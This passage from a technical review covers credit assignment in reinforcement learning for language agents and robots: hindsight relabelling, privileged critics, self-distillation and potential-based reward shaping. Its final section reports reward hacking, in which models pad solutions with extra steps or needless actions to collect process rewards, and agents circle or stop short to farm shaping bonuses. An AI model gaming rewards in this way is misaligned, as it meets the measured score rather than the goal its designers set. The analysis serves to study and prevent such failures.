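One test used strings of $n$ bits, in which the agent flips one bit per step and has to match a random target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random almost never succeeds. A standard value learner solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Relabelling turns an attempt that aimed for 111 and ended at 010 into a successful example of reaching 010, and the network generalizes from such examples to targets it has never reached.

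Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of reach, and pick up a box and move it to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the learner solved none of these tasks, and a bonus for visiting rare states helped only slightly, and only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly, although half of the pick-and-place attempts in training began with the box already in the gripper. Sliding was the most sensitive to the choice of $g'$ and worked well only when the new goals were states the arm reached later in the same attempt. On a physical arm, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noisy observations.

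Relabelling helps where GRPO gets no signal, because every attempt succeeds at some goal. But mistakes in a relabelled attempt no longer count as mistakes under the new goal. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel for under £100 and books one for £120. If the new goal is a hotel for under £150, every step looks right, including the one that broke the original limit. The agent can discover that mistake only from other attempts that kept to a limit.

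Relabelling is also biased when outcomes depend on chance. Andrychowicz and colleagues justify reusing a step for another goal on the grounds that the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds. That is true of any goal fixed in advance, but HER chooses the new goal based on the outcome. Suppose a machine dispenses a red or a blue ball with equal probability, while a slower route always produces a red one with a penalty of 0.2. For an agent that wants red, the machine is worth 0.5 and the slow route 0.8. After relabelling, every ball from the machine counts as a success at getting that colour. If the original goals are red and blue equally often, and each attempt adds four relabelled copies to the memory, the machine appears to produce red 90% of the time when the agent wants it, so the learner prefers the machine. The bit-flipping task involves no chance, so this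 bias doesn't arise there.

### Failed attempts as lessons for language agents

A robot's goal is a position, so a program can read the relabelled goal from the final state. For a language agent, a person or a model has to work out what the attempt achieved and write a matching request. In *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4o-mini lists what a failed attempt accomplished and writes a request that it would have satisfied, and Qwen2.5-72B checks the match. For example, an agent that finds no supplier under a price cap may still have compared seven suppliers correctly, which would be a success if the user had asked for a comparison. The agent in training then imitates the relabelled attempts and learns from preference pairs, in which the same attempt is a better answer to the new request than to the original one.

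Ding collected 3,000 failed attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the WebArena websites and kept 2,144 after relabelling them with new requests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained only on successful attempts completed 17.8% of 200 held-out tasks. Adding the relabelled failures raised this to 26.5%. When Ding attached random requests to the failures instead, the model still reached 20.4%, so nearly a third of the gain seems not to depend on whether the requests are right, though the rest does. Human annotators judged 2.9% of the accepted requests invalid. Removing the confidence filter raised that share to 15% and cut success to 22.3%.

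The gains were largest for attempts that stopped early or broke a constraint, and smallest for those where a tool crashed, since a crash leaves little to relabel. Ding also discards attempts with major reasoning errors. The method therefore learns least from the failures where knowing which step was wrong would be most useful.

Chance is a problem for imitation too, because imitation teaches the agent how often each action preceded an outcome, which is the hindsight distribution from the previous section. In the coloured-ball example, an agent that had used both routes equally often would learn to use the machine for one in three requests for a red ball. The checks on the request don't prevent this, because a lucky attempt satisfies its new request as fully as a skilful one.

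*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) lets the model rewrite the steps as well as the goal. In a small text-based grid world, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The method, ECHO, had the model write a short plan for fetching the star and stored it in the agent's notes, without changing the model's weights. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without such notes. A rewritten plan may describe something that never happened, so Hu and colleagues had the agent follow 40 of them. It reached the goal in 34 cases, and only two of the failures came from impossible steps. On a second benchmark, in which the agent gathers information from simulated colleagues, a simpler method that stores general reflections was slightly more accurate than ECHO.

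Two other methods are closer to the original idea. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels failures to add positive examples to a knowledge base. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot policy's failures during training, so that progress on the tasks it accomplished can carry over to the one it can't yet do.

### Critics that know the answer

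A critic used in training can be given the answer, even though the agent must work without it. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to write a Python function with a simulated human partner. The agent gets a vague description and up to ten rounds to ask questions, and hidden unit tests then return pass or fail. The critic is also given the reference code, so it can rate a question about an edge case as useful if the code treats that case specially.

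The critic gives each turn a score $u_t$, based on the average log-probability of its tokens. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better ($\tau^+$) and one worse ($\tau^-$), by modelling the probability that the better one wins as

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau^+} u_t - \sum_{t \in \tau^-} u_t\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

These scores then serve as rewards for training the agent. As in SPA-RL, the loss constrains only the sums, so how the critic divides each sum among turns depends on what it learns from many pairs. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods, enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match GPT-4o on these tasks.

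A critic that is given the answer can still assign the right credit on average to an agent that isn't, as in the earlier example of the file on one of two servers. Reading the index, which shows the file's location, also keeps its credit of 0.1, because the critic predicts what an agent without the answer will achieve. A critic that instead scored steps by whether they were necessary might give this step less credit, because the index is unnecessary when the location is already known.

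Judges built on a general language model are more prone to that error. In *CriticSearch* (2025), a frozen model reviews a search agent's completed attempt alongside the reference answer and judges whether each search was useful. These judgements become rewards for individual turns. *PROVER*, the method of *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relies less on its judge, which only picks out a segment that may have been decisive. Fresh runs from that point determine the credit.

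### Tracing an answer back to its clues

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaces a general judgement of usefulness with a checklist. Before any attempt is scored, a language model with web access uses the question and its known answer to find the facts, or clues, that connect them. For a question whose answer was the skincare brand CeraVe, it found six clues, including the ingredient ceramides, L'Oréal's purchase of the brand and the year L'Oréal's founder graduated. A scoring model then compares each step of an attempt with the clues. Each step's score starts at 1.0 and stays between 0 and 2.

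| What the step does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

In one failed attempt at the CeraVe question, the agent scored 1.8 at step 22 for connecting ceramides to the brand, and 2.0 at step 35 for verifying two more clues. At step 56 it dropped CeraVe for a wrong candidate and scored 0.2. Across 8,500 attempts, nearly 10% of the steps in failed attempts scored above 1.0, and about 4% of the steps in successful ones scored below 1.0.

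Lu and colleagues first use the scores to weight the steps that a 4-billion-parameter model imitates, then use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. Starting from the same imitation-trained model, ordinary GRPO reached 33.5% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, while reinforcement learning with the step scores reached 37.3%. Using the step scores also beat GRPO on the other four benchmarks, by 2.0 to 5.0 points.

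The discount in this method is only 0.25, so a clue adds a quarter of its score to the step before it and under 2% to the step three earlier. A search that starts a line of inquiry therefore gets almost no credit for discoveries made much later. The checklist is also built around one main route to the answer, so an agent that finds another route will miss some of the clues. Because verifying a clue earns as much as finding it, an agent could raise its reward by checking the same fact repeatedly. Agents trained on the scores did make longer attempts, which Lu and colleagues interpret as better exploration.

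### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no separate critic. After an attempt, the model rereads its own output with feedback added to the prompt, and the changes in its token probabilities become the credit. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call the model with the feedback the self-teacher and the model without it the student. For task $x$, feedback $f$ and earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, the credit for a possible next token $y$ is

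$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In one of their examples, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes `range(1, n + 1)` and gets the feedback "Don't include n." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Before feedback | After feedback | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
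| `+ 1`, treated as one token | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| `)` in place of `+ 1` | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.20 |

The method, SDPO, assigns credit to the mistake but not to `return`. It also assigns credit to the closing bracket, which the model never wrote, because it compares whole distributions of possible tokens. With a softmax and a step size of 1, as in the two-tool task, one update lowers the probability of `+ 1` from 0.90 to 0.80. GRPO would lower the probability of every token in the failed answer. SDPO can also learn when all attempts fail, since error messages differ between failures even if the reward is the same.

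The formula looks like the logarithm of a hindsight ratio, but SDPO's prompt includes the feedback and requests a correct solution, so the probabilities reflect what the model would now do instead. If the model treated "this attempt failed" as evidence about its actions, as HCAPO's scoring is meant to make it do, its mistakes would become more probable. SDPO's probabilities don't measure any difference in expected return. If the feedback contains a successful solution with other variable names, the credit may penalize the student's names, even though they don't affect the return. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that the credit is biased with respect to the reward.

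On competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Some of the gain came from the richer feedback alone, since SDPO still beat GRPO when its credit was averaged over all tokens of an answer, making it as coarse as GRPO's. The method depends on how well the model uses feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model it did worse than GRPO. The teacher also has to change slowly. When the teacher was the latest version of the student, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down, whereas a teacher frozen at the start gave 48.8%.

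### From tokens to turns

An agent's environment responds only to whole turns, so Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, add up the log-ratios of all tokens in turn $k$ to get a single number $e_k$. Their teacher doesn't see the outcome. It sees a "skill", a short description of useful subgoals and actions that the method retrieves for the task. The outcome enters separately, through the GRPO score and through the group's success rate $B_0$, which serves as a starting estimate of the chance of success. After each turn the estimate becomes

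$$B_k = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{B_0}{1-B_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,k-j} e_j\Big),$$

and the turn's importance is the change $B_k - B_{k-1}$. Suppose $B_0 = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and two turns in a row have $e = 2$. The first raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.88 and the second only from 0.88 to 0.98, because success already looked likely.

In a successful attempt, turns that raise the estimate get more than the average share of the positive score. In a failed attempt, turns that lower the estimate get more of the negative score, an adjustment that HCAPO's scores can't provide. The adjustment never reverses the sign of the GRPO score, so a misleading skill can misplace credit but can't penalize turns in a successful attempt.

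With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, AgentOPSD reached 89.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 81.2% for GRPO and 88.4% for StepOPSD, which scores each turn in isolation. On WebShop it reached 79.7%, below the 82.8% of another self-distillation method, SDAR, but the gap is only four tasks out of 128. Using $e_k$ directly instead of the change in the estimate lowered the ALFWorld result to 82.8%. These comparisons are noisy, since a setting that barely changed the GRPO score gave 83.6% on ALFWorld, about two points above GRPO itself.

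Training on the teacher's probabilities without the outcome was far worse. On questions that require searching, it lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.7% to 0.0% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 33.9% to 6.2%. The smaller model did worse with skills in its prompt than without them, so its teacher gave poor guidance from the start. That can't fully explain the declines, because skills in the prompt slightly helped the larger model.

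### Copying a teacher that knows too much

A well-informed teacher can do harm, as the example of the two servers shows. Suppose the feedback includes the file's location, and the teacher gives a probability of 0.98 to opening that server directly and 0.01 each to opening the other server and reading the index. The student can't see the location, so it learns a compromise between the teacher's distributions for the two cases. SDPO's basic loss is the average divergence of the student from the teacher. A student that minimized it would open server 1 about 96% of the time and read the index less than 2% of the time. It would succeed in 88% of attempts, whereas an agent that always read the index would never fail. The critic that was given the location avoided this problem because it scored the agent's actions by their results. Here the student copies the teacher's behaviour, which rarely includes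 reading the index because the teacher already has the location.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found a similar effect in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 13,054 tokens per answer on its own, including 183 words such as "wait" and "maybe". With the full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 such words. They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the answers written without the solution changed its results little, but training on those written with it cut the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.8% to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions lowered the score by a relative 40% or so, while GRPO raised it slightly.

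Hübotter and colleagues had treated the same change as an improvement. In a chemistry example, the GRPO-trained model wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated itself and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in a response one-seventh as long. Kim and colleagues argue that both results can hold. Short, confident reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of tasks and the test tasks are similar, but unfamiliar problems require the model to detect when its reasoning may be wrong and try another approach. An agent on an unfamiliar website is closer to the second case.

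The kind of information the teacher sees also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, points out that a bare answer gives the teacher nothing to think through, while a worked solution at least includes the reasoning. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), teachers that saw only the correct answer lowered the student's scores, and a worked solution to an unrelated problem did better than the answer. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), teachers that saw only the problem often matched or beat those that saw its solution. The largest gains came when the teacher reasoned at length and the student didn't. In those cases the student was probably learning a way of reasoning, so its improvement is poor evidence that the solution identified the right tokens to credit.

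There is less evidence of this kind for agents. *PR-OPD* (2026) has the agent write a skill from each finished attempt and finds that the skill improves the teacher's actions but barely changes its token probabilities, so it trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations instead. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also finds that adding feedback to the teacher's prompt is not enough, and trains the agent to predict the environment's responses as well. The agent can use such predictions when it acts, because they depend only on what it has already seen and done.

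## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but an added reward, such as a bonus for picking up a key, can also change which policy collects the most reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that never does so. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, for example an estimate of how close the state is to success. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

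$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount used in the return. Whatever the potential, the optimal policies with this addition are the same as those without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward has this property in every environment.

### Why the added rewards cancel

An attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ collects a total shaping reward of

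$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted with the same weight when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent has no influence over its starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Starting the sum at a later state $s$ shows that shaping lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so every action's advantage is unchanged.

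In the two-tool task, let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential equal the value, with a potential of 0 at the end. The shaped rewards then equal the credits from return decomposition with an accurate predictor, so picking A earns +0.35 immediately. Shaping lowers every attempt's total reward by 0.45, whichever tool the agent picks and whether or not it succeeds.

With $\gamma = 1$, a simple argument shows why other forms are unsafe. Suppose two routes between the same pair of states collect 0.3 and 0.1 in added reward. If the task's own reward is 0.1 higher for the second route, the agent should take it, but the added reward makes the first route's total higher. To be safe in every environment, the total added reward must be the same along all routes between any two states. We can then define $\Phi(s)$ as the amount collected on the way to $s$, which makes every added reward a difference in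 potential. Other changes may be safe for a single known task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

### The potential at the end

The proof requires $\Phi(s_N) = 0$. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why this condition matters, using an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10. Setting both final potentials to 0 makes the agent prefer the second, which is the correct choice.

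A time limit also creates final states. If an agent runs out of turns in a state with potential 0.9, the shaping reward on its last step must subtract that 0.9, even though the same state keeps its potential in attempts that continue.

ProCredit rewards each increase in the fraction of checks passed and does not subtract the final progress when the attempt ends, so a failed attempt keeps the reward for its partial progress. Suppose success earns 1 and full progress adds 0.5. A policy that completes the task in 20% of attempts and passes no checks in the rest averages 0.30, while a policy that always passes 90% of the checks but never completes the task averages 0.45. If partial progress is worth something to the user, it should be part of the task's own reward.

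### The discount inside the formula

Many designers reward the plain increase in progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. We can split this into the correct shaping reward and a remainder:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The remainder is an amount the agent receives on every step, proportional to the progress of its current state. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an attempt that never ends, an agent with only this reward maximizes its accumulated progress and has a reason to stay in states where progress is already high.

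Suppose a robot holds a plug just above its socket, at progress 0.9. Pushing the plug in succeeds with probability 0.4, which earns a reward of 1 and raises progress to 1. Otherwise the plug falls and progress drops to 0 for good. With plain differences in progress, pushing is worth $0.4 \times 1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.9 = -0.10$ and holding still is worth 0, so the robot never pushes. With the correct formula, pushing is worth $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$ and holding still forever is worth $-0.9$. Pushing is then better by 0.4, the same as without shaping.

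Robo-Dopamine's potential comes from a vision-language model trained on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate a task's progress. On three real-robot tasks, removing the policy-invariant shaping cut average success from 85.0% to 41.3%, as robots stopped in states that were only good enough. On ten simulated tasks, agents with the full method ended at 81.0% and agents with only the final reward at 79.9%, but the full method took 395 attempts to reach 80% of its final level, compared with 560 for the final reward alone. Faster learning towards much the same result is what we would expect from the theorem. The gap was larger on eight real-robot tasks, 95.2% against 68.0%, but the baseline there used a different training method.

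The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds despite errors in the potential, but it doesn't cover errors in the task's reward. In Robo-Dopamine the same model supplies both, because the robot earns its reward of 1 when the model's estimate of progress reaches 0.95. A robot that found a way to look finished without completing the task would still earn the reward. The model correctly judged the outcome of 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts at three tasks. Tan and colleagues' proof also assumes that attempts never end, so Grześ's condition still applies to real attempts, which do end.

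When $\gamma = 1$, as in much training of language agents, the remainder disappears, so adding the plain difference in potential to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the final potential is 0. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents with a fixed number of steps, although its experiments set every potential to 0. *SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on text length, which the theorem for a fixed discount doesn't directly cover.

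### Potentials that change during training

A learned potential improves as training goes on. Researchers once thought that it had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that it need not, as long as each step subtracts the potential that the old state had when the agent arrived there:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t).$$

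The terms still cancel in pairs. A program that updates the potential mid-attempt and then recomputes the old state's number would break the cancellation.

Devlin and Kudenko tested an extreme case in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the shaping rewards never converged. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers it an open problem how the speed of such changes affects a learner's stability.

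A potential can depend on text the agent has already written, because that text is part of the history. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the result for potentials over everything that precedes the next action. But the potential must not depend on that action, since the remaining shift would then be $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$ and would differ between first actions. The agent must not choose the starting potential either, because it could then raise its return by rating its starting position as low as possible.

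Rewarding an action for its probability under another model also breaks the guarantee. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such terms don't cancel and can change the optimal policy. Suppose a reference model picks tool B 90% of the time and tool A otherwise, and the agent receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log-probability of its chosen tool under that model. The bonus favors B over A by $2.2\alpha$, which exceeds A's true lead of 0.70 when $\alpha$ is above 0.32.

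Bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states can also change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts these bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy.

### A different starting point for the learner

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does to a learner. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values and moves each entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros in its table, and another that receives none but starts with $Q(s,a) = \Phi(s)$. Let $\Delta$ be the change in an entry since the start. For the second learner, the error that drives the update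 is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(\Phi(s') + \Delta(s',a')\big) - \Phi(s) - \Delta(s,a) = r + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\Delta(s',a') - \Delta(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is the first learner's error. Given the same experience, the two tables therefore change by the same amounts, and their entries always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values works the same way with either table.

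A good potential gives the learner a head start. In the earlier chain of fifty states, an unshaped learner needed about 500 successes before the first state reached half its correct value. With a potential of 1 in every state before the end, its estimates would be right from the beginning. A bad potential has the same effect as bad starting values, and Wiewiora notes that when these are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent may never find it. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the equivalence between shaping and starting values fails for potentials that change, because starting values are set before those changes happen.

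A similar result holds for PPO. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that if the critic has learned $V - \Phi$, the one-step changes $\delta_t$ are the same as those of an unshaped agent whose critic has learned $V$. Shaping can therefore help only while the critic is inaccurate. In the two-tool task with $\lambda = 0$, using the value as the potential lets an untrained critic that outputs 0 everywhere give A its correct +0.35, whereas without shaping A would get no credit.

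With $\lambda = 1$, the credit for a step is the full return minus $\Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts only as a baseline, which can reduce noise but adds no information about which action was better. If every attempt so far has failed, the full shaped return from a state is $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent did there. A learner that looks only one step ahead gets a signal, because it favours actions that raise the potential until its critic learns that they end in failure. The help that shaping gives before the first success therefore comes from critic errors that happen to favour useful actions.

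### Potentials from language and vision models

A potential can be wrong without changing which policy is best, so an inexpensive but unreliable model can help supply it. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a vision-language model two images of a robot's workspace and ask which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these preferences. Their method, VLM-PBRS, turns the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9 and sets it to 0 at the end of an attempt. That final drop subtracts at most 0.9 from the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the total stays positive. Whenever the scores change, the method recomputes the stored shaping rewards.

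The models had 8 and 16 billion parameters and often compared images incorrectly. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 75.3% across seven tasks, while always picking the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model picked the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. VLM-PBRS still learned faster than an agent with only the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On a button-pressing task where the labels were 59.4% accurate, it also beat a reward designed by people with access to the exact positions of objects.

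The most useful comparison is with RL-VLM-F, which adds the learned score directly to the reward, whereas VLM-PBRS uses it as a potential. RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning a good policy for pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. Both methods used preferences from vision-language models, so the results support using the score as a potential, although each result averages only five runs.

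Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with labels of controlled accuracy on a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. When every label was wrong, agents started out worse than those trained without shaping but still learned to optimize the task's own reward. They eventually overtook the unshaped agents, perhaps because even a misleading potential made them explore more. Agents learned clearly faster once label accuracy reached 60%.

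Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the idea to a language model that breaks a task into subgoals and scores progress on the current one. They check the theorem on a task with three states, where the best policy stays the same under four different potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the reward. However, their calculation keeps the final potential, which Grześ's condition removes. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of $0.9 - 1 + 0.81 = 0.71$, where 0.81 is the final potential's contribution. This term didn't change the best policy here, but a final potential of −2 would have. Ignoring the shift common to both policies, finishing would be worth $0.9 - 1.62 = -0.72$, less than the −0.47 from moving between the first two states forever.

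The formula has another flaw, which the three-state test can't detect because that test has no subgoals. Each step scores both the old and the new state against the old subgoal. When the agent finishes a subgoal, its score is near 1, but the next step subtracts its score on the new subgoal, which is near 0. The agent therefore keeps nearly the whole score for every completed subgoal, including useless ones. In a test on 20 tasks, the model's plans averaged 8 subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the reference plans. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would make the scores cancel again. The paper doesn't show how shaping affects learning speed, because the team turned it off in the training run to avoid about two model calls per step.

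Language models can also write a reward function as code, without basing it on a potential function. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for small grid worlds. In one with lava, the first version of the code lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. On a harder key-and-door task, revising the code after short trial runs raised success to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. Such rewards can work very well, but they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so someone has to check what the agent learned from them.

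### Policies still in training

The theorem compares the returns of whole policies, but a learner adjusts its policy using short stretches of experience. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the effect of this difference with PPO agents that could see only a small area around themselves on a 9 × 9 grid. The agents had to find the single gap in a wall or a strip of lava. The potential was the negative distance to the goal, measured either in a straight line or along the shortest open path.

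On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning, but the straight-line potential made no detectable difference. It also more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Lava ends the attempt, so it has a potential of 0, which is higher than that of any square on the way to the goal. Halfway there, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has not yet learned to expect the goal's reward can still be drawn to the lava.

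Even with the shortest-path potential, some runs on the wall task with the smallest view got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal. Adding a constant to the potential, which changes whether standing still brings a small bonus or a small penalty, didn't fix this. With a bonus that rewarded approaching the goal but never penalized moving away, all 20 runs failed to learn the task.

Practical training also rescales rewards, so the equivalences hold only approximately. If GRPO scores only whole attempts, correct shaping has no effect, because every attempt in the group receives the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ and subtracting the group average cancels it. Methods for language agents therefore tend to credit each part of an attempt separately with its change in potential. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from the results of a group of attempts and turns their differences into advantages, but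 states the invariance result only for fixed potentials. *TACO* (2026) uses changes in an approximate value under GRPO's normalization and calls the theorem "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". If a method divides the shaping rewards of different turns by different standard deviations, a gain in potential on one turn no longer cancels an equal loss on the next.

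## How added rewards come to displace the intended goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but at first did not penalize it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

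If a cyclist is rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for retreating, it can earn more by circling than by arriving. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre of approach earns 0.001 and arriving earns 1. Ignoring discounting, riding straight to the goal earns 2. A lap of a circle 60 metres across earns 0.06, so after 34 laps the cyclist has earned more than it would have by riding straight to the goal. Subtracting 0.001 for each metre of retreat would make every lap worth 0, as the shaping theorem requires.

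Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its measured reward without achieving what the designer intended. In language model training, added rewards have caused this in at least four ways. The agent may be able to collect a bonus repeatedly, or it may keep pursuing a score that no longer tracks success. Normalization can turn a tiny bonus into a strong training signal, and the sum of step scores can be high despite a fatal mistake.

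### Bonuses an agent can keep collecting

A process reward is a reward for an intermediate step, so the agent may be able to earn more of it by changing what counts as a step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a language model to check maths solutions step by step and used its judgements as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model. One of their formulas was

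$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where the checker marks $k$ of the $n$ steps correct, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with one bad step in four earns 0.30. If the model splits the three good steps into 39, the same solution earns 0.39. The trained model did something similar: a problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on, with simple additions spread over several steps. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the team compared.

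Another formula had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The formula gave each of a solution's $K$ steps a reward of $+1/K$ or $-1/K$, subtracted the average step reward $\mu$ from each, and credited each step with the sum of its own result and all later ones. In a fully correct solution, the step rewards add to 1, but the subtraction removes $\mu$ once per step, so the first step's credit is proportional to $1 - K\mu$. With $\mu = 0.1$, that is 0 for ten steps and 0.9 for one.

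An agent can choose steps that score well without making progress on the task. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule for scoring steps on ALFWorld. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. They standardized these scores across all steps of a task's attempts and added them to the GRPO advantage. The agent soon stopped taking steps with no effect, but it spent more time looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects, which satisfied the rule but didn't help with the task. Its validation success rate first rose above plain GRPO's, then fell to 11.7% at iteration 60, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

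The rule measured progress poorly, so a better measure should help. Fan and colleagues' own method, DM-PRM, asks a commercial model whether each step made progress towards the task and uses its probability of "yes" as the score. At iteration 60, the agent trained with these scores succeeded 71.1% of the time, and looking, examining and checking the inventory had dropped from 23% of its steps to 3%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but the differences are large. After full training, DM-PRM reached a success rate of 90.0% and GRPO 66.3%, averaged over three runs.

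Even a sensible score can reward the wrong behaviour if training compares it with the wrong baseline. On WebShop, an untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so its purchases score badly while its searches score well. Suppose purchases average 0.2, searches average 0.6 and all steps average 0.4. If the baseline is the average for all steps, a fairly good purchase scoring 0.35 gets negative credit, while a below-average search scoring 0.50 gets positive credit. Fan and colleagues' agent learned to browse more and buy less with this baseline. They then compared each step only with steps of the same kind, which changes the credits in the example to +0.15 for the purchase and −0.10 for the search. With that change, DM-PRM raised WebShop success from 59.1% to 72.2%. Researchers can detect the problem before training starts by comparing the average scores of each kind of action.

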